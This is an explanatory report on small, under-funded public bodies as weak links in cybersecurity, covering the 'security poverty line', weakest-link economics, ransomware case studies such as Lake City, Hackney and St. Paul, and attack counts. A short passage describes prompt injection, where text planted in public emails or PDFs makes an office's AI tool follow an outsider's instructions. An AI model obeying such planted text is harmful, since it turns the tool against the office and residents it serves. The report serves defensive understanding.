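# Under-resourced public bodies as weak links in the risk from AI agents

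## What makes a public body a weak link?

Local public bodies run emergency call lines, water supplies, lower courts, schools, welfare payments, and property and tax records. Nearly all of these services now depend on networked computers, and many of the bodies that run them are small. A low-capacity institution is a public body that lacks the money, staff or expertise to secure, oversee and restore the technology it depends on. Criminals have attacked such bodies for years, and AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own may make those attacks cheaper. A weak link is a member of a connected system whose failure harms the other members, however well they protect themselves. Whether a small town is a weak link depends on what it connects to.

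### The bodies and their technology

The United States has an unusually large number of local governments. The Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) counted 91,438 of them in 2025: 3,031 counties, 19,489 municipalities, 16,184 townships, 12,535 independent school districts and 40,199 special districts, which provide particular services such as utilities, libraries or fire protection. France divides similar work among about 35,000 communes, Germany among nearly 11,000 municipalities and Sweden among 290.

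American counties coordinate emergency and police response, run elections, supply water, operate school districts and hold sensitive personal data, according to AFCEA's *A Crucial First Look at the Nation's Cyber Attack Surfaces*, a magazine account of research at the University of Maryland. GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress, reports that such services increasingly rely on the internet.

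Part of the equipment is operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical things such as pumps, valves and treatment plants. A fault in office IT stops a bill or a permit, while a fault here can stop the water or change what is in it. The products are often poorly protected when they leave the factory. A review of 45 product families, which ITIF's *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* cites, found at least one trivial, exploitable flaw in every one. (ITIF is a Washington think tank.)

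Small bodies seldom look after all this themselves. Many pay a managed service provider, a company that runs IT for many customers, often through remote access to their systems. This gives a town skills it could not hire, but it also gives the company's staff, and anyone who steals their passwords, a way into the town's systems. Small bodies also get help from shared services, where a state, a region or a supplier does IT or security work once for many public bodies. A common example is a security operations centre, a team that watches networks for intrusions and responds to them.

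The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US federal government's civilian cyber defence agency. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is a non-profit security service for state and local governments, and it received federal funding until September 30, 2025. Congress authorised $1 billion over fiscal years 2022 to 2025 for the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program (SLCGP), a set of federal grants.

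### Low capacity and the security poverty line

Henley (2026), in *Why small municipalities have become cybercriminals favorite prey*, describes a city of 12,000 residents that had a one-person IT department, no plan for responding to an attack, no cyber insurance, and backups that nobody had tested in over a year. Such small staffs are common. Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (2024) gives results from the 2023 edition of a yearly self-assessment, in which 80% of 4,210 state and local organisations reported fewer than five dedicated security employees and 70% reported too little funding. Participation is voluntary, so the figures probably miss some of the worst-off bodies because they have nobody free to complete the assessment.

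Help Net Security's *Local governments struggle to defend critical infrastructure as threats grow* reports that many state and local bodies spend less than $100,000 a year on cybersecurity and that some have no dedicated budget at all. Most also cannot borrow or make a large emergency investment. Old systems limit what the money can buy. ITIF explains that many of these systems cannot run modern security software, support current encryption and login standards, or connect to central monitoring tools. A town with such systems may be unable to connect to a state's security operations centre even when the state offers the service free.

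Wendy Nather, a security executive who once ran security for the Texas Education Agency, coined the term "security poverty line". Cisco's *Breaking the cycle of security poverty* (2023) quotes Nather's definition, "the line below which an organization cannot be effectively protected", and the four things that organisations below it lack: money, expertise, capability and influence. Capability means freedom to act. For example, a body that does not run its own network cannot install protections on it. Influence means power over suppliers, and a small customer is unlikely to get a software company to fix a fault sooner.

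In *Q&A*, Nather told the journalist Lindsey O'Donnell-Welch about starting a state government job with no budget and no staff. According to the abstract of *Falling Off the Edge, and How to Help*, a talk by Nather (2025), one year's budget cuts can be enough to push an organisation below the line. The line has no agreed position. Jisc, the technology body for British universities, reports from an earlier Nather talk that when security experts had to name the minimum set of tools, their lists ranged from four to thirty-one, so the term describes a predicament well but doesn't measure it.

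### Ransomware and AI agents

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data, usually after copying it, so that criminals can demand payment. A city with perfect backups can restore its files, but criminals can still publish its residents' data. *UMD Researchers Calculate Cyberattack Risk for All 50 States* (Tucker, 2025) recounts that Columbus, Ohio, did not pay a demand of nearly $2 million in 2024, and the stolen records began circulating on the dark web. According to Henley, criminals like to target small governments because voters will not go without the services these governments provide, which creates political pressure to pay, and because very few people protect their systems.

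An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using software tools over many steps, with little or no human direction at each step. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which returns an answer and waits, an agent runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command until it finishes or gets stuck. The same process works for a criminal probing a network or a planning office sorting permit applications.

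Connor Heaton (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, an article for the National League of Cities, warns small offices about both criminals' use of AI and the offices' own use. Cheaper attacks let criminals profitably target a wider range of organisations. An office that lets an AI tool read outside documents also exposes itself to prompt injection, in which text planted in those documents makes the tool follow an outsider's instructions. The text can arrive in an email or a PDF form from a member of the public.

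### Sum, best effort, lowest effort

In economics, "weakest link" describes one way that separate efforts can combine to provide a public good. Security that several parties share is a public good because everyone benefits no matter who provides it, so each party is tempted to leave the work to the others. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer examined how the provision of a public good changes with the way separate efforts combine. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied Hirshleifer's three cases to computer systems and explained them using a walled city. In the first case, the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall that everybody helps to build, so the sum of the efforts counts. In the second, the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point. In the third, there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

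All three cases exist in public-sector computing. Security depends on everyone's total effort when insecure webcams are used to flood a site with traffic, which has knocked global retailers offline in an example Jisc takes from Nather. The flood grows with the number of badly secured devices, and no single camera makes much difference, so Nather's comparison of insecurity to pollution fits this case well. Security depends on the best effort when one team spots a malicious web address and blocks it for every subscriber, since a second team that finds the same address adds nothing. It depends on the lowest effort when every county can log into a statewide system, since an intruder needs only one badly kept account. Varian says that most real systems mix the cases.

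Each party *i* chooses its effort *x* to maximise *P·v − c·x*, where *P* is the chance that the system holds, *v* is the party's gain if it does, and *c* is its cost per unit of effort. *P* rises with the combined effort, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. The three cases differ only in whether the combined effort is the sum, the maximum or the minimum of the individual efforts. Under the sum and best-effort (maximum) rules, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free-ride. Under the lowest-effort (minimum) rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing party, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone.

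Suppose four towns share a lowest-effort system, whose security depends on the member that makes the least effort, and value it equally. A unit of effort costs three of them 1 and costs the fourth, which has no IT staff, 5. The fourth town stops once another unit is worth no more than 5 to it, and the other three stop there too, because further effort by them alone would not make the system more secure. At that point, one more unit from all four would cost 8 in total and be worth 5 to each town, or 20. The three better-off towns would therefore gain by paying part of the fourth one's costs. If all four had the same costs, they would not stop too early, and Varian shows that this holds for a group of any size. Adding members makes a lowest-effort system less reliable because it raises the odds of including one for whom security is very expensive.

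*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three rules in experiments. Theory predicted that free riding would be least under the lowest-effort rule and greatest under the best-effort rule, and the results strongly agreed. Laboratory games are very different from county budgeting, but they suggest that the weak member of a connected system is more likely to lack resources than to be shirking. Nather similarly says, from experience, that scolding such organisations for not caring does not help.

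A lack of money also makes it harder to strengthen weak links by penalising them. Varian finds that when security depends on whichever party makes the least effort, a standard of due care, with damages only for those who fall short of it, brings about the best level of effort. Making a party pay for any failure, whatever care it took, does not always do so. In his model, however, every party can buy as much effort as it likes. A town below the security poverty line cannot, and a fine would come out of the same budget that pays for its security.

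Varian also sketches what happens when an attacker enters the model. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. For example, if protecting a town costs 1 for every 10 at stake, and attacking it costs 2 for every 10 a criminal could win, the criminal stays away. If AI agents cut the cost of attacking to 0.5, the criminal has the advantage even though nothing about the town has changed. A tool that cut the cost of defence by the same proportion would restore the old balance, provided the town had someone to run it.

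### A hundred towns

If 100 towns each have a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, and assuming for now that the breaches are independent, the chance that every town avoids one is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%. At least one breach is therefore about 99% likely. If 90 of the towns cut their risk to 1% while the other ten stay at 5%, the chance of at least one breach falls to about 76%. If those ten also reach 1%, it falls to about 63%.

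| Yearly chance of a breach | Chance of at least one breach | Expected number of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in all 100 towns | 99% | 5 |
| 1% in 90 towns, 5% in ten | 76% | 1.4 |
| 1% in all 100 towns | 63% | 1 |

Real attackers do not always find the worst-defended town, so this is less severe than Varian's lowest-effort rule, under which improving 90 towns would achieve nothing. Weak-link reasoning matters to outsiders only where one breach can harm others. If each town's breach hurts only that town, the last column applies, and improving 90 towns prevents 72% of the damage. If all 100 connect to a state agency that a single intruder could bring down, the middle column applies, and the agency's risk has fallen by less than a quarter.

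In the bottom row, a hundred well-run towns still have at least one breach in most years, so a large connected group cannot rely on prevention. It has to limit what an intruder in one town can reach, and it needs resilience, the ability to keep essential services running during an attack and to restore the rest quickly.

The weakest assumption is that towns fail independently. Towns that use the same software or the same managed service provider tend to fail together, which means more quiet years and a few terrible ones, though the yearly average stays the same.

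### From local failure to wider harm

An attack on a public body can harm residents even if it doesn't spread. Heaton reports that when ransomware hit Cleveland Municipal Court in early 2025, the court closed for a week, background checks stopped and staff had to reschedule dozens of trials. Defendants waiting for hearings and employers waiting for checks have no other court to go to.

Intruders can also move between public bodies whose systems are connected. NASCIO and Deloitte's *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026), a survey of state security chiefs, gives the example of a state benefit system that counties administer, where a breach in one county could threaten the state's own systems. The survey also found that 63% of the chiefs had little or no confidence in the protection of information held by local government and public universities, up from 35% in 2022. This figure measures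 worry rather than breaches that spread, and the chiefs have reason to want more control over local systems. In Tucker, Christopher Shank, a former adviser to Maryland's governor, recalls an actual case in which hackers got into a unit of county government and disabled the state health department at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. This is one official's recollection, but it describes the spread from a local body to the state that the weak-link argument depends on.

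Many public bodies can also fail at once. According to ITIF, a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit exposed data from more than 2,700 organisations in 2023, including several state agencies. The weak link in that case was the supplier, rather than the bodies that relied on it. AI agents could produce a similar pattern without a common supplier if one attacker could use them against hundreds of unconnected towns in the same week.

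The main objection is that most municipal incidents stay local. A town can lose its billing system for a month without affecting the neighbouring county. On that view, the country has tens of thousands of separate weak points that harm their own residents when they fail, but few weak links. Much earlier research assumed this. In *Measuring the size and severity of the integrated cyber attack surface*, the Maryland research mentioned above, Harry, Sivan-Sevilla and McDermott (2025) say that others had studied counties as "islands of insecurity", and they set out to measure the counties' combined exposure. They used public scanning data to map 42,735 internet-facing devices belonging to 3,095 US counties, 98% of the total. More populous counties exposed more services and more kinds of entry point, while less populous counties faced greater risk from known software flaws, as one would expect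 of places with nobody to install updates.

The study does not refute the objection, because it totals the exposure of many counties, and that total could be large even if every breach stayed where it began. According to the study, an exposed service is also not necessarily one that anyone can or will attack. Stronger evidence against the objection would be a record of breaches that spread from one public body to another, or reached many of them through a shared supplier. Later evidence, especially on shared suppliers, addresses this question.

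## What happens to a town hit by ransomware?

Even an attack confined to one town can shut down its phones, bill payments and courts for weeks. Most ransomware attacks on towns unfold in roughly the same order. Criminals break into the network, spread through it, copy data, lock files and demand money. The town shuts down its network, works on paper, decides whether to pay, and rebuilds its systems. Meanwhile, its stolen records may appear online.

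### Before the ransom note

Attackers often get in by simple means. The ICO (2024), the UK's data protection regulator, found that the intruders who attacked Hackney, a London borough council, in October 2020 had used a dormant account with an insecure password and taken advantage of missing security updates. Hackney rejects the finding, and a spokesperson said the regulator had "misunderstood the facts and misapplied the law" (BBC News, *Council criticised by regulator over cyber attack*). In Nevada, where an attack in August 2025 disrupted state services for almost a month, a state employee had mistakenly downloaded malicious software, according to the state's after-action report, summarised in AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. Officials in Fort Scott, Kansas, suspect a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link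 or file (Topping, 2026, *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack*).

Once inside, intruders look for accounts with wider access and for the most important machines, which can take days or months. The Nevada employee downloaded the software as early as May, three months before anyone discovered the attack. St. Paul, Minnesota, noticed its intruder sooner but still lost the use of its network. According to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026), security systems detected suspicious activity on July 25, 2025, in accounts tied to a critical backup server. Staff disabled the accounts and isolated the affected servers, hired an incident-response firm the next day, and had cut off remote access for most employees by July 27. On July 28 they shut down the wider network, after detecting that the hackers were encrypting data, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials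 still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025).

Intruders have good reason to attack backups, since a town that can restore its own files has less need to pay. Hackney's attackers deleted 10% of the council's backup before staff stopped them. Lake City, Florida, with about 12,000 people, kept its backups on the same network as everything else. When ransomware struck in June 2019, the city lost access to the network and the backups, according to Pulse Uganda's *They paid nearly a half million in ransom. Where's the data?*, a reprint of a press report from that summer.

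Specialists searching a hacked network can miss signs that data was copied. On August 10, more than two weeks into St. Paul's outage, MPR News' *St. Paul continues to grapple with ransomware attack* (2025) reported the city's statement that it had found no evidence of stolen data. The next day, the attackers published about 43 gigabytes of stolen data.

### Shutdown and paper working

Most staff first notice the attack when their computers stop working. At 7:30 a.m. on June 10, Lake City employees found that neither their computers nor their phones worked. IT workers hurried through the building telling people to unplug their machines, but the ransomware had already locked about 16 terabytes of files.

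Much of the outage that residents notice happens because the town shuts down its own systems. A town that cannot tell how far an intruder has got has to switch off healthy systems along with infected ones. Suisun City, California, shut down its entire IT network on August 7, 2026, to contain the malicious software and preserve evidence for federal investigators, according to its *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026). Lancaster, Ohio, a city of about 42,000, had taken its computers offline the day before, after ransom notices appeared on several of them. Topping (2026) reports in *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline* that outside experts had advised the city to disconnect every personal computer while it investigated. When Baltimore shut down its networks in May 2019, it lost all its email and much of its phone system, which ran over the internet, according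 to New America's *The Case for Paying the Ransom*.

Staff then switch to methods that do not need the network. Lake City took cash and money orders for water and gas bills, wrote receipts by hand, and sent documents to its attorney by car or fax. Its risk manager described "trying to run the city like it was 1950". Fax may also be unavailable, as in Washburn County, Wisconsin, where an attack in August 2026 took down both the phone and fax lines, according to IANS's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Local Governments Across Four States* (2026).

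Suisun City lost 911 call routing and the systems that dispatch police and fire crews. Its dispatchers moved their work to the Solano County dispatch center, and officers and firefighters kept answering calls. Connections between public bodies can spread harm, but here the county's spare capacity kept an emergency service running.

### What residents lose

Delays that seem minor to council staff can be severe for people who depend on the council. In *London Borough of Hackney (20 010 923)*, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2021) upheld a complaint against Hackney. A resident, called Miss B in the decision, told the council on October 2, 2020, that her son now received a disability allowance, which entitled her to more housing benefit. She sent proof on October 9. The attack came on October 11, before the council had revised her claim.

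Hackney lost all its benefit systems for more than six months. The council's first reply to Miss B's complaint advised her to keep paying her usual council tax, although that bill was already too high. It corrected her benefit only in July 2021, ten months after her circumstances changed, and even then could not say when it would pay about £1,100 it still owed her for the autumn and winter. The ombudsman accepted that the attack was beyond the council's control, but found the council at fault for the delay and recommended £250 in compensation for severe hardship. Other people whose circumstances changed that autumn must have faced similar problems, because the council could not process many types of claim even after it had recovered the systems.

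Hackney also ran social care and public housing on its own systems. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, says the attack stopped these critical services, and that the council was still recovering two years later and permanently lost some data. The ICO says the attackers copied 9,605 records, and that the council acknowledged a meaningful risk of harm to 230 people.

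Attacks on courts and licensing offices delay the people and businesses that depend on them. After the attack on Cleveland Municipal Court in February 2025, background checks were still late weeks after the court reopened, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware gang says it hacked Cleveland Municipal Court* (2025). Nevada residents could not get driver's licences, and employers there could not check new hires. Baltimore could not record property sales. Atlanta police permanently lost years of video from patrol cars. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2018) reported that the police chief was concerned the loss could weaken drunk-driving cases where an officer's testimony was not enough.

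Towns can reduce some of this harm just by relaxing their billing rules. *Mississippi mayor says ransomware incident led city to shut down systems* (Greig, 2026) reports that Vicksburg, which disclosed an attack on October 1, 2026, promised no late penalties or utility shut-offs during its investigation. Suisun City, by contrast, mailed water disconnection notices in mid-August, when most of City Hall was closed and its counter could take only cash or cheques. It then postponed the shut-off date twice, by a total of four weeks.

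### Deciding whether to pay

Lake City's decision is the best documented. According to ProPublica's *The Extortion Economy*, the attackers asked for 86 bitcoin, then worth about $700,000. The city had cyber insurance through the Florida League of Cities, which shared the risk with Beazley, an insurer at Lloyd's of London. Beazley thought the price was much too high, and a negotiating firm got it down to 42 bitcoin, or about $460,000. The city would owe a $10,000 deductible.

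City IT staff and a local company were having some success recovering the deleted backup files, but the insurer Beazley recommended paying the ransom because a long recovery would have cost more than the policy's $1 million limit. At an emergency meeting on June 24, the city manager recommended the payment without mentioning the backup work, and the council approved it unanimously without asking a question. "Our insurance company made [the decision] for us," a city spokesman said. The mayor said later that he had known about the backup work but preferred the cheaper option.

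Other cities have responded differently to ransom demands. Atlanta refused to pay $51,000 in 2018 because it did not want to reward attackers and had no guarantee that payment would restore its systems (Sneed, 2019, *What Cities Can Learn From Atlanta's Cyberattack*). Newark, New Jersey, paid $30,000 after an attack that US prosecutors attribute to the same two men as Atlanta's. New Bedford, Massachusetts, offered $400,000 from its insurance in response to a demand for more than $5 million, and restored from backups when the attackers refused (Stateline, 2020, *Ransomware Attacks Prompt Tough Question for Local Officials*).

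### Restoration and leaked data

Recovery can take weeks even when a town has the decryption key. Lake City's key took about 12 hours to unlock each terabyte, so 16 terabytes would have taken eight days of continuous work even if nothing had gone wrong. Nearly a month after the attack, much of the data was still locked. The city clerk had spent years digitising more than a century of municipal records, and she did not know whether thousands of pages would need scanning again.

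Whether or not it pays, a town also has to make sure the intruder is gone. St. Paul reset the passwords of about 3,500 employees. It also abandoned old applications it had been trying to replace for years, and launched a new permitting system early. In Lancaster, officials said they might never restore some of the remaining data and programs because of security concerns.

Pensacola, Florida, refused a $1 million demand in December 2019 and recovered fully from backups within two weeks. The attackers posted what they said was a two-gigabyte archive of city files. The city spent about $372,000 on a security assessment and on identity protection for 57,000 residents and employees, although officials did not think the attackers had reached personal data.

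The files leaked from St. Paul came from a Parks and Recreation drive and held personal details of 12,484 people, including Social Security numbers. An outside firm had to review the files to identify whom the city should notify, and the city published its report on that review in July 2026, almost a year after the theft. Paying the ransom might have kept the files off the leak site, but a victim cannot check that a criminal has destroyed every copy.

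### Twelve attacks side by side

The table compares the main cases, with Nevada's state government included for scale. Dashes mark details that officials have not published or that are missing from accounts of the attack.

| Victim | Main services lost | Recovery | Demand | Paid? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 2018 | Utility billing, traffic court payments, some police systems | Traffic court normal after 25 days | $51,000 | No | $8.5m spent by August 2019 |
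| Baltimore, 2019 | Email, phones, water bills, property taxes | Weeks for some services, many months for others | About $76,000 | No | More than $19m, including disruption |
| Riviera Beach, 2019 | – | – | – | Yes, about $600,000 | – |
| Lake City, 2019 | Phones, email, utility payments, records | Much data still locked after nearly a month | About $700,000 | Yes, about $460,000 | $10,000 deductible, about $300,000 of upgrades |
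| Hackney, 2020 | Benefits, social care, housing | Some services not normal until 2022 | – | – | About £12m |
| Cleveland Municipal Court, 2025 | All court operations | Reopened after 17 days, still impaired weeks later | – | – | – |
| St. Paul, 2025 | Online payments, internal systems | 75% of systems after 89 days | Amount unpublished | No | $2.5m for the immediate response |
| Nevada, 2025 | Driver's licences, background checks | Nearly a month | – | – | At least $1.5m, covered by insurance |
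| Lancaster, 2026 | Office computers, some card payments | About 90% of data and programs after 22 days | – | – | – |
| Suisun City, 2026 | 911 routing, dispatch, City Hall | City Hall fully open after 46 days | Amount unpublished | – | – |
| Fort Scott, 2026 | City Hall, core network | Six days | – | – | – |
| Vicksburg, 2026 | Utility payments | – | – | – | – |

The figures in the "recovery" column need care because some refer to offices reopening, others to systems running or files being restored. For the Cleveland court closure, the table uses Comparitech's figure of 17 days, whereas Heaton's account has the court closed for a week. The difference may depend on whether a partial reopening counts. Ransomware had also shut Cleveland's City Hall for nearly two weeks less than a year earlier (Ideastream Public Media, *'Cyber incident' shutters Cleveland Municipal Court for days*, 2025). In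 Suisun City, the outage continued after the counters reopened, and the mayor estimated that the network could need several more months (CBS News, *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident*).

### What refusing and paying really cost

Atlanta and Baltimore became the standard warning about refusing to pay a ransom. By August 2019, Atlanta had spent about 170 times the ransom demanded, and Baltimore had spent $5.3 million, about 70 times its demand. The Justice Department's figure for Baltimore is more than $19 million, about 250 times the demand, and includes the effects of disrupted services such as online tax and water payments.

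These ratios exaggerate the price of refusing, because a city that pays still has to investigate, clean up and repair whatever let the criminals in. They also include work that was overdue. The well-known $17 million projection for Atlanta came from a confidential report obtained by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. It combined about $6 million of existing contracts with $11 million of possible further costs, and did not make clear how much the city would have spent without an attack. *Ransomware Hopefully Not Coming Soon to a Computer Near You* (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 2019) describes the $11 million as money for system upgrades and other defences against future attacks. Atlanta's auditor had already warned in 2010 that there was no money for disaster recovery plans. An audit published two months before the attack found 1,500 to 2,000 severe vulnerabilities in monthly scans, with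 no sign over more than a year that anyone had dealt with the underlying causes.

Lake City gives a more useful comparison, since officials there considered both paying and not paying for the same attack. The police spokesman who spoke for the city thought it could have recovered most of its files without paying, at perhaps three times the cost, or about $1.4 million against a ransom of $460,000. He was defending a decision the city had already made, so the true ratio may have been lower, but even three is far below 170. Lake City still had to spend about $300,000 on upgrades after paying the ransom, and expected to pay $60,000 a year for a new cloud backup system.

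A single case can also skew totals across many towns. Stateline's review of press reports found that local governments paid at least $1.9 million in ransoms in 2019, while refusing to pay cost state and local governments at least $27.1 million in recovery, upgrades and lost revenue. Baltimore accounted for $18 million of that, by Stateline's count, or about two-thirds. Pensacola also refused, and its bill was little more than a third of the ransom demanded. The cost of refusing depends largely on whether the town can restore its own data.

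What happens also depends on who covers the costs. Lake City's council weighed a $10,000 deductible against costs that might exceed its insurance policy. Baltimore had no cyber insurance. In Jackson County, Georgia, insurance covered lawyers and credit monitoring, but the county paid the ransom of about $400,000 itself. Lake City's manager told Stateline that refusing to pay is easier for richer communities, which fits Nather's account of the security poverty line.

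Whether a town pays the ransom affects other towns, even those that share no network with it. The FBI warns that paying encourages further attacks. Refusing can also help criminals if it goes badly. According to the Justice Department, the group that attacked Baltimore used the damage there to threaten later victims. Refusing helps other towns most when the victim recovers quickly and cheaply, which requires having working backups before the attack.

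Paying a ransom does not guarantee that a town will be safe from further attacks. Castle Work (2026), in *Winona County paid $128K ransom after cyberattack; then was attacked again*, reports that Winona County, Minnesota, paid $128,000 and was then attacked again. The two attacks came in January and April 2026, and that December the governor authorised state disaster aid towards the costs of both, according to MPR News' *Gov. Walz authorizes state disaster aid for Winona County cyberattacks* (2026). The second attack may have had nothing to do with the payment, but paying evidently did not keep the county safe for even four months.

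### Why some outages were short

Fort Scott recovered in six days. City staff detected the attack at about 7:45 in the morning, isolated the first affected machine and shut down the core network. Police, fire and industrial control systems kept running because they were on separate networks. The rest of the city had a "flat" network, one without internal barriers, and the ransomware reached machines at City Hall, the golf course, the airport and the freshwater plant. At the plant, it reached office-type computers but not the operational technology, which was on a separate network. During the recovery, the city divided up its network so that it could cut off individual sites in future.

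Lake City's police and fire departments were on a separate server and also escaped. The city was able to set up a few terminals at the police station for other employees. In Suisun City, emergency dispatch went down along with planning, finance and human resources. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted by IANS, took this as a sign that critical services shared too much infrastructure or depended on each other too much. Separation did not shorten the wait for ordinary services, though. Lancaster's 911 and water systems were unaffected, but its office staff were still missing some data and programs three weeks later.

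For ordinary services, backups mattered more. Fort Scott lost about a week of data on two computers. Pensacola had backups of its major systems and recovered fully in two weeks. Lake City and Hackney had backups that the attackers could reach, and both had a much harder time. Evidently, backups need to be kept where an intruder who controls the main network cannot reach them, and staff need to have practised restoring from them.

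Services hosted by outside suppliers often kept running. Suisun City's permit portal and public records request system did not depend on the city's internal network, so residents could use both throughout. But outside hosting moves the risk to the supplier, as the MOVEit breach showed.

The effect of outside help is harder to judge, because the worst-hit places ask for the most of it. Pensacola's staff restored their systems without any, and Fort Scott's did it largely by working longer shifts. St. Paul had the FBI, private specialists and a Minnesota National Guard cyber team, which stayed for 17 days, and it was still restoring systems three months after the attack. The Guard may still have helped. St. Paul's chief information officer said her own people were excellent but too few, and a Guard officer said he already had the phone numbers of everyone who turned up. The city paid its employees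 on time and kept 911 running throughout. According to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026), services such as consulting made up more than $2 million of the $2.5 million response. Minnesota contributed $1.2 million in disaster aid. These figures give an idea of what a town without a Guard team or a state grant would have to pay.

Size complicates all these comparisons. A city government with thousands of employees has more systems to check than a small Kansas town, and more old software that will not restart. A dozen cases are too few to show how much of Fort Scott's speed came from good separation, early detection or having less to rebuild.

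### What goes unrecorded

The public record overrepresents bad outcomes. When a town blocks an attack, no counters close and no news story appears, so nobody can compare the defences of towns that were breached with those of towns that weren't. Short outages can also go unrecorded. On the day of its attack, Fort Scott told residents that it had computer and phone problems. It first publicly called the event ransomware two weeks later, at a commission meeting, when everything was working again. A town that recovered as fast and never held such a briefing would not appear in any list of cases.

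Towns that disclose an attack often leave out the technical details that would help others most, such as how the hackers got in. St. Paul's officials declined to explain this. Lancaster has not identified its entry point, and Vicksburg said it would release no technical information that could interfere with its investigation or security. Riviera Beach's city manager, citing the FBI, would not discuss the case with Stateline at all. Officials can have good reasons for silence during an investigation, but they may also want to avoid blame. Lake City fired its IT director during the recovery, and he sued, saying the city had made him a scapegoat. The fullest explanations of how intruders got in come from Hackney, where a regulator investigated and published its findings, and from Nevada, where the state released its own report.

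## How often are small public bodies attacked, and what do they lack?

Nobody has a complete count of attacks on public bodies, partly because towns can keep short outages quiet. A research site, the FBI and journalists have each made partial counts, using different definitions of a victim and an attack.

### The main counts

The most widely quoted American figure is 525 ransomware attacks on government bodies from 2018 to 2024. It comes from *Ransomware attacks on US government organizations have cost over $1.09 billion*, by Comparitech, a technology review site that keeps a database of such attacks. The count includes state departments, ports, tribal governments, police forces and libraries as well as towns and counties. Comparitech counts schools separately.

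| Year | Attacks | Average downtime (days) | Estimated cost | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 43 | 12 | $65m | – |
| 2019 | 118 | 15 | $193m | 63,000 |
| 2020 | 93 | 15 | $156m | 215,000 |
| 2021 | 59 | 7 | $53m | 486,000 |
| 2022 | 41 | 42 | $202m | 1,328,000 |
| 2023 | 83 | 16 | $162m | 849,000 |
| 2024 | 88 | 30 | $262m | 2,345,000 |

Attacks have not returned to their 2019 peak, but criminals now take far more data. Much of that increase comes from attacks on large bodies. Three attacks, on Florida's health department, Rhode Island's benefits system and the city of Columbus, accounted for about 80% of the records exposed in 2024.

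Comparitech recorded 187 ransomware attacks on government bodies worldwide in the first half of 2026, or just over one a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Agencies Falling Victim to Ransomware Daily, Warns Study* (2026). Of these, 31% were in the United States, and victims had confirmed only 89 of the 187. The total was 13% higher than in the second half of 2025, but 10% lower than the 208 that Comparitech's *Government ransomware roundup* (2025) gives for the first half of 2025. Attacks on governments rose sharply in 2024 and early 2025 and have since gone up and down without a clear trend.

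In TechNewsWorld's *Local Governments Face Increasing Cyberattacks* (2026), Bob Maley, security chief at the risk-assessment company Black Kite, says the median ransom demand on government bodies was $100,000 in the first half of 2026, a fifth of the figure six months earlier. Maley thinks attackers are setting prices that a small municipality can afford. Infosecurity Magazine calls the $100,000 a mean, but it is almost certainly a median. The magazine also reports a $3.1 million demand on a South African state bank, and it would take at least 30 other demands of almost nothing to bring the mean down to $100,000. The median is also the better guide for a small town, because a few huge sums distort the mean. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) gives an average payment of $1.88 million across all sectors in the second quarter of 2026, and a median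 of $150,000.

The FBI counts only the ransomware attacks that victims report. It received 3,611 ransomware complaints from all sectors in 2025, up from 3,156 in 2024, according to SC Media (2026). CyberScoop (2026) reports that government was among the five sectors with the most complaints, but health care came first with 278, according to TechTarget's *FBI IC3* (2026). Government bodies therefore filed fewer than 278, or under 8% of the total. Victims who filed complaints in 2024 reported just over $12 million in losses. Columbus alone spent $7.3 million recovering from its attack that year, so the FBI's loss figures must leave out most recovery costs.

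Local reporting can find attacks that national counts miss. Focal News' *Bay Area Cities Hit by Ransomware as Hackers Target Public Agencies* (2026) describes an investigation that found cyberattacks on at least 60 public institutions around San Francisco since 2019. Comparitech found 41 ransomware attacks on government bodies in all of California from 2018 to 2024. The two counts only partly overlap, because the investigation included universities, public health plans and all kinds of cyberattack, including some that diverted public money into fraudulent accounts.

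### How Comparitech reached $1.09 billion

Comparitech found published recovery costs for 67 government bodies. It divided each body's cost by the number of days its systems were disrupted, which gave an average of $131,074 a day, and used that average to estimate the cost of the other attacks. When it did not know how long an outage had lasted, it used an average length. Comparitech calls the result the cost of downtime, but it consists mainly of recovery bills, such as the $12 million that Suffolk County, New York, spent on new hardware. It excludes what residents lost while services were down.

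The daily rate is probably too high for a small town, because some of the largest bills came from larger places such as Baltimore, Dallas and Suffolk County. At that rate, Pensacola's two-week recovery would have cost $1.8 million, but the city reported spending about $372,000. Lake City's month of disruption would have cost almost $4 million, about five times what it paid for the ransom and upgrades together. The calculation also uses the doubtful $17 million projection for Atlanta.

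The daily rate also ranged from $232,948 in 2018 to $23,796 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, that year's estimated 2,603 days of downtime would have cost $62 million instead of $262 million. Other choices lower the estimate. When a body described its outage vaguely, Comparitech used the shortest reading, counting "several days" as three, and the total leaves out undisclosed attacks. The true cost could be well above or below $1.09 billion, and the figure is a poor guide to what any one small town should expect to lose.

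### What distorts the counts

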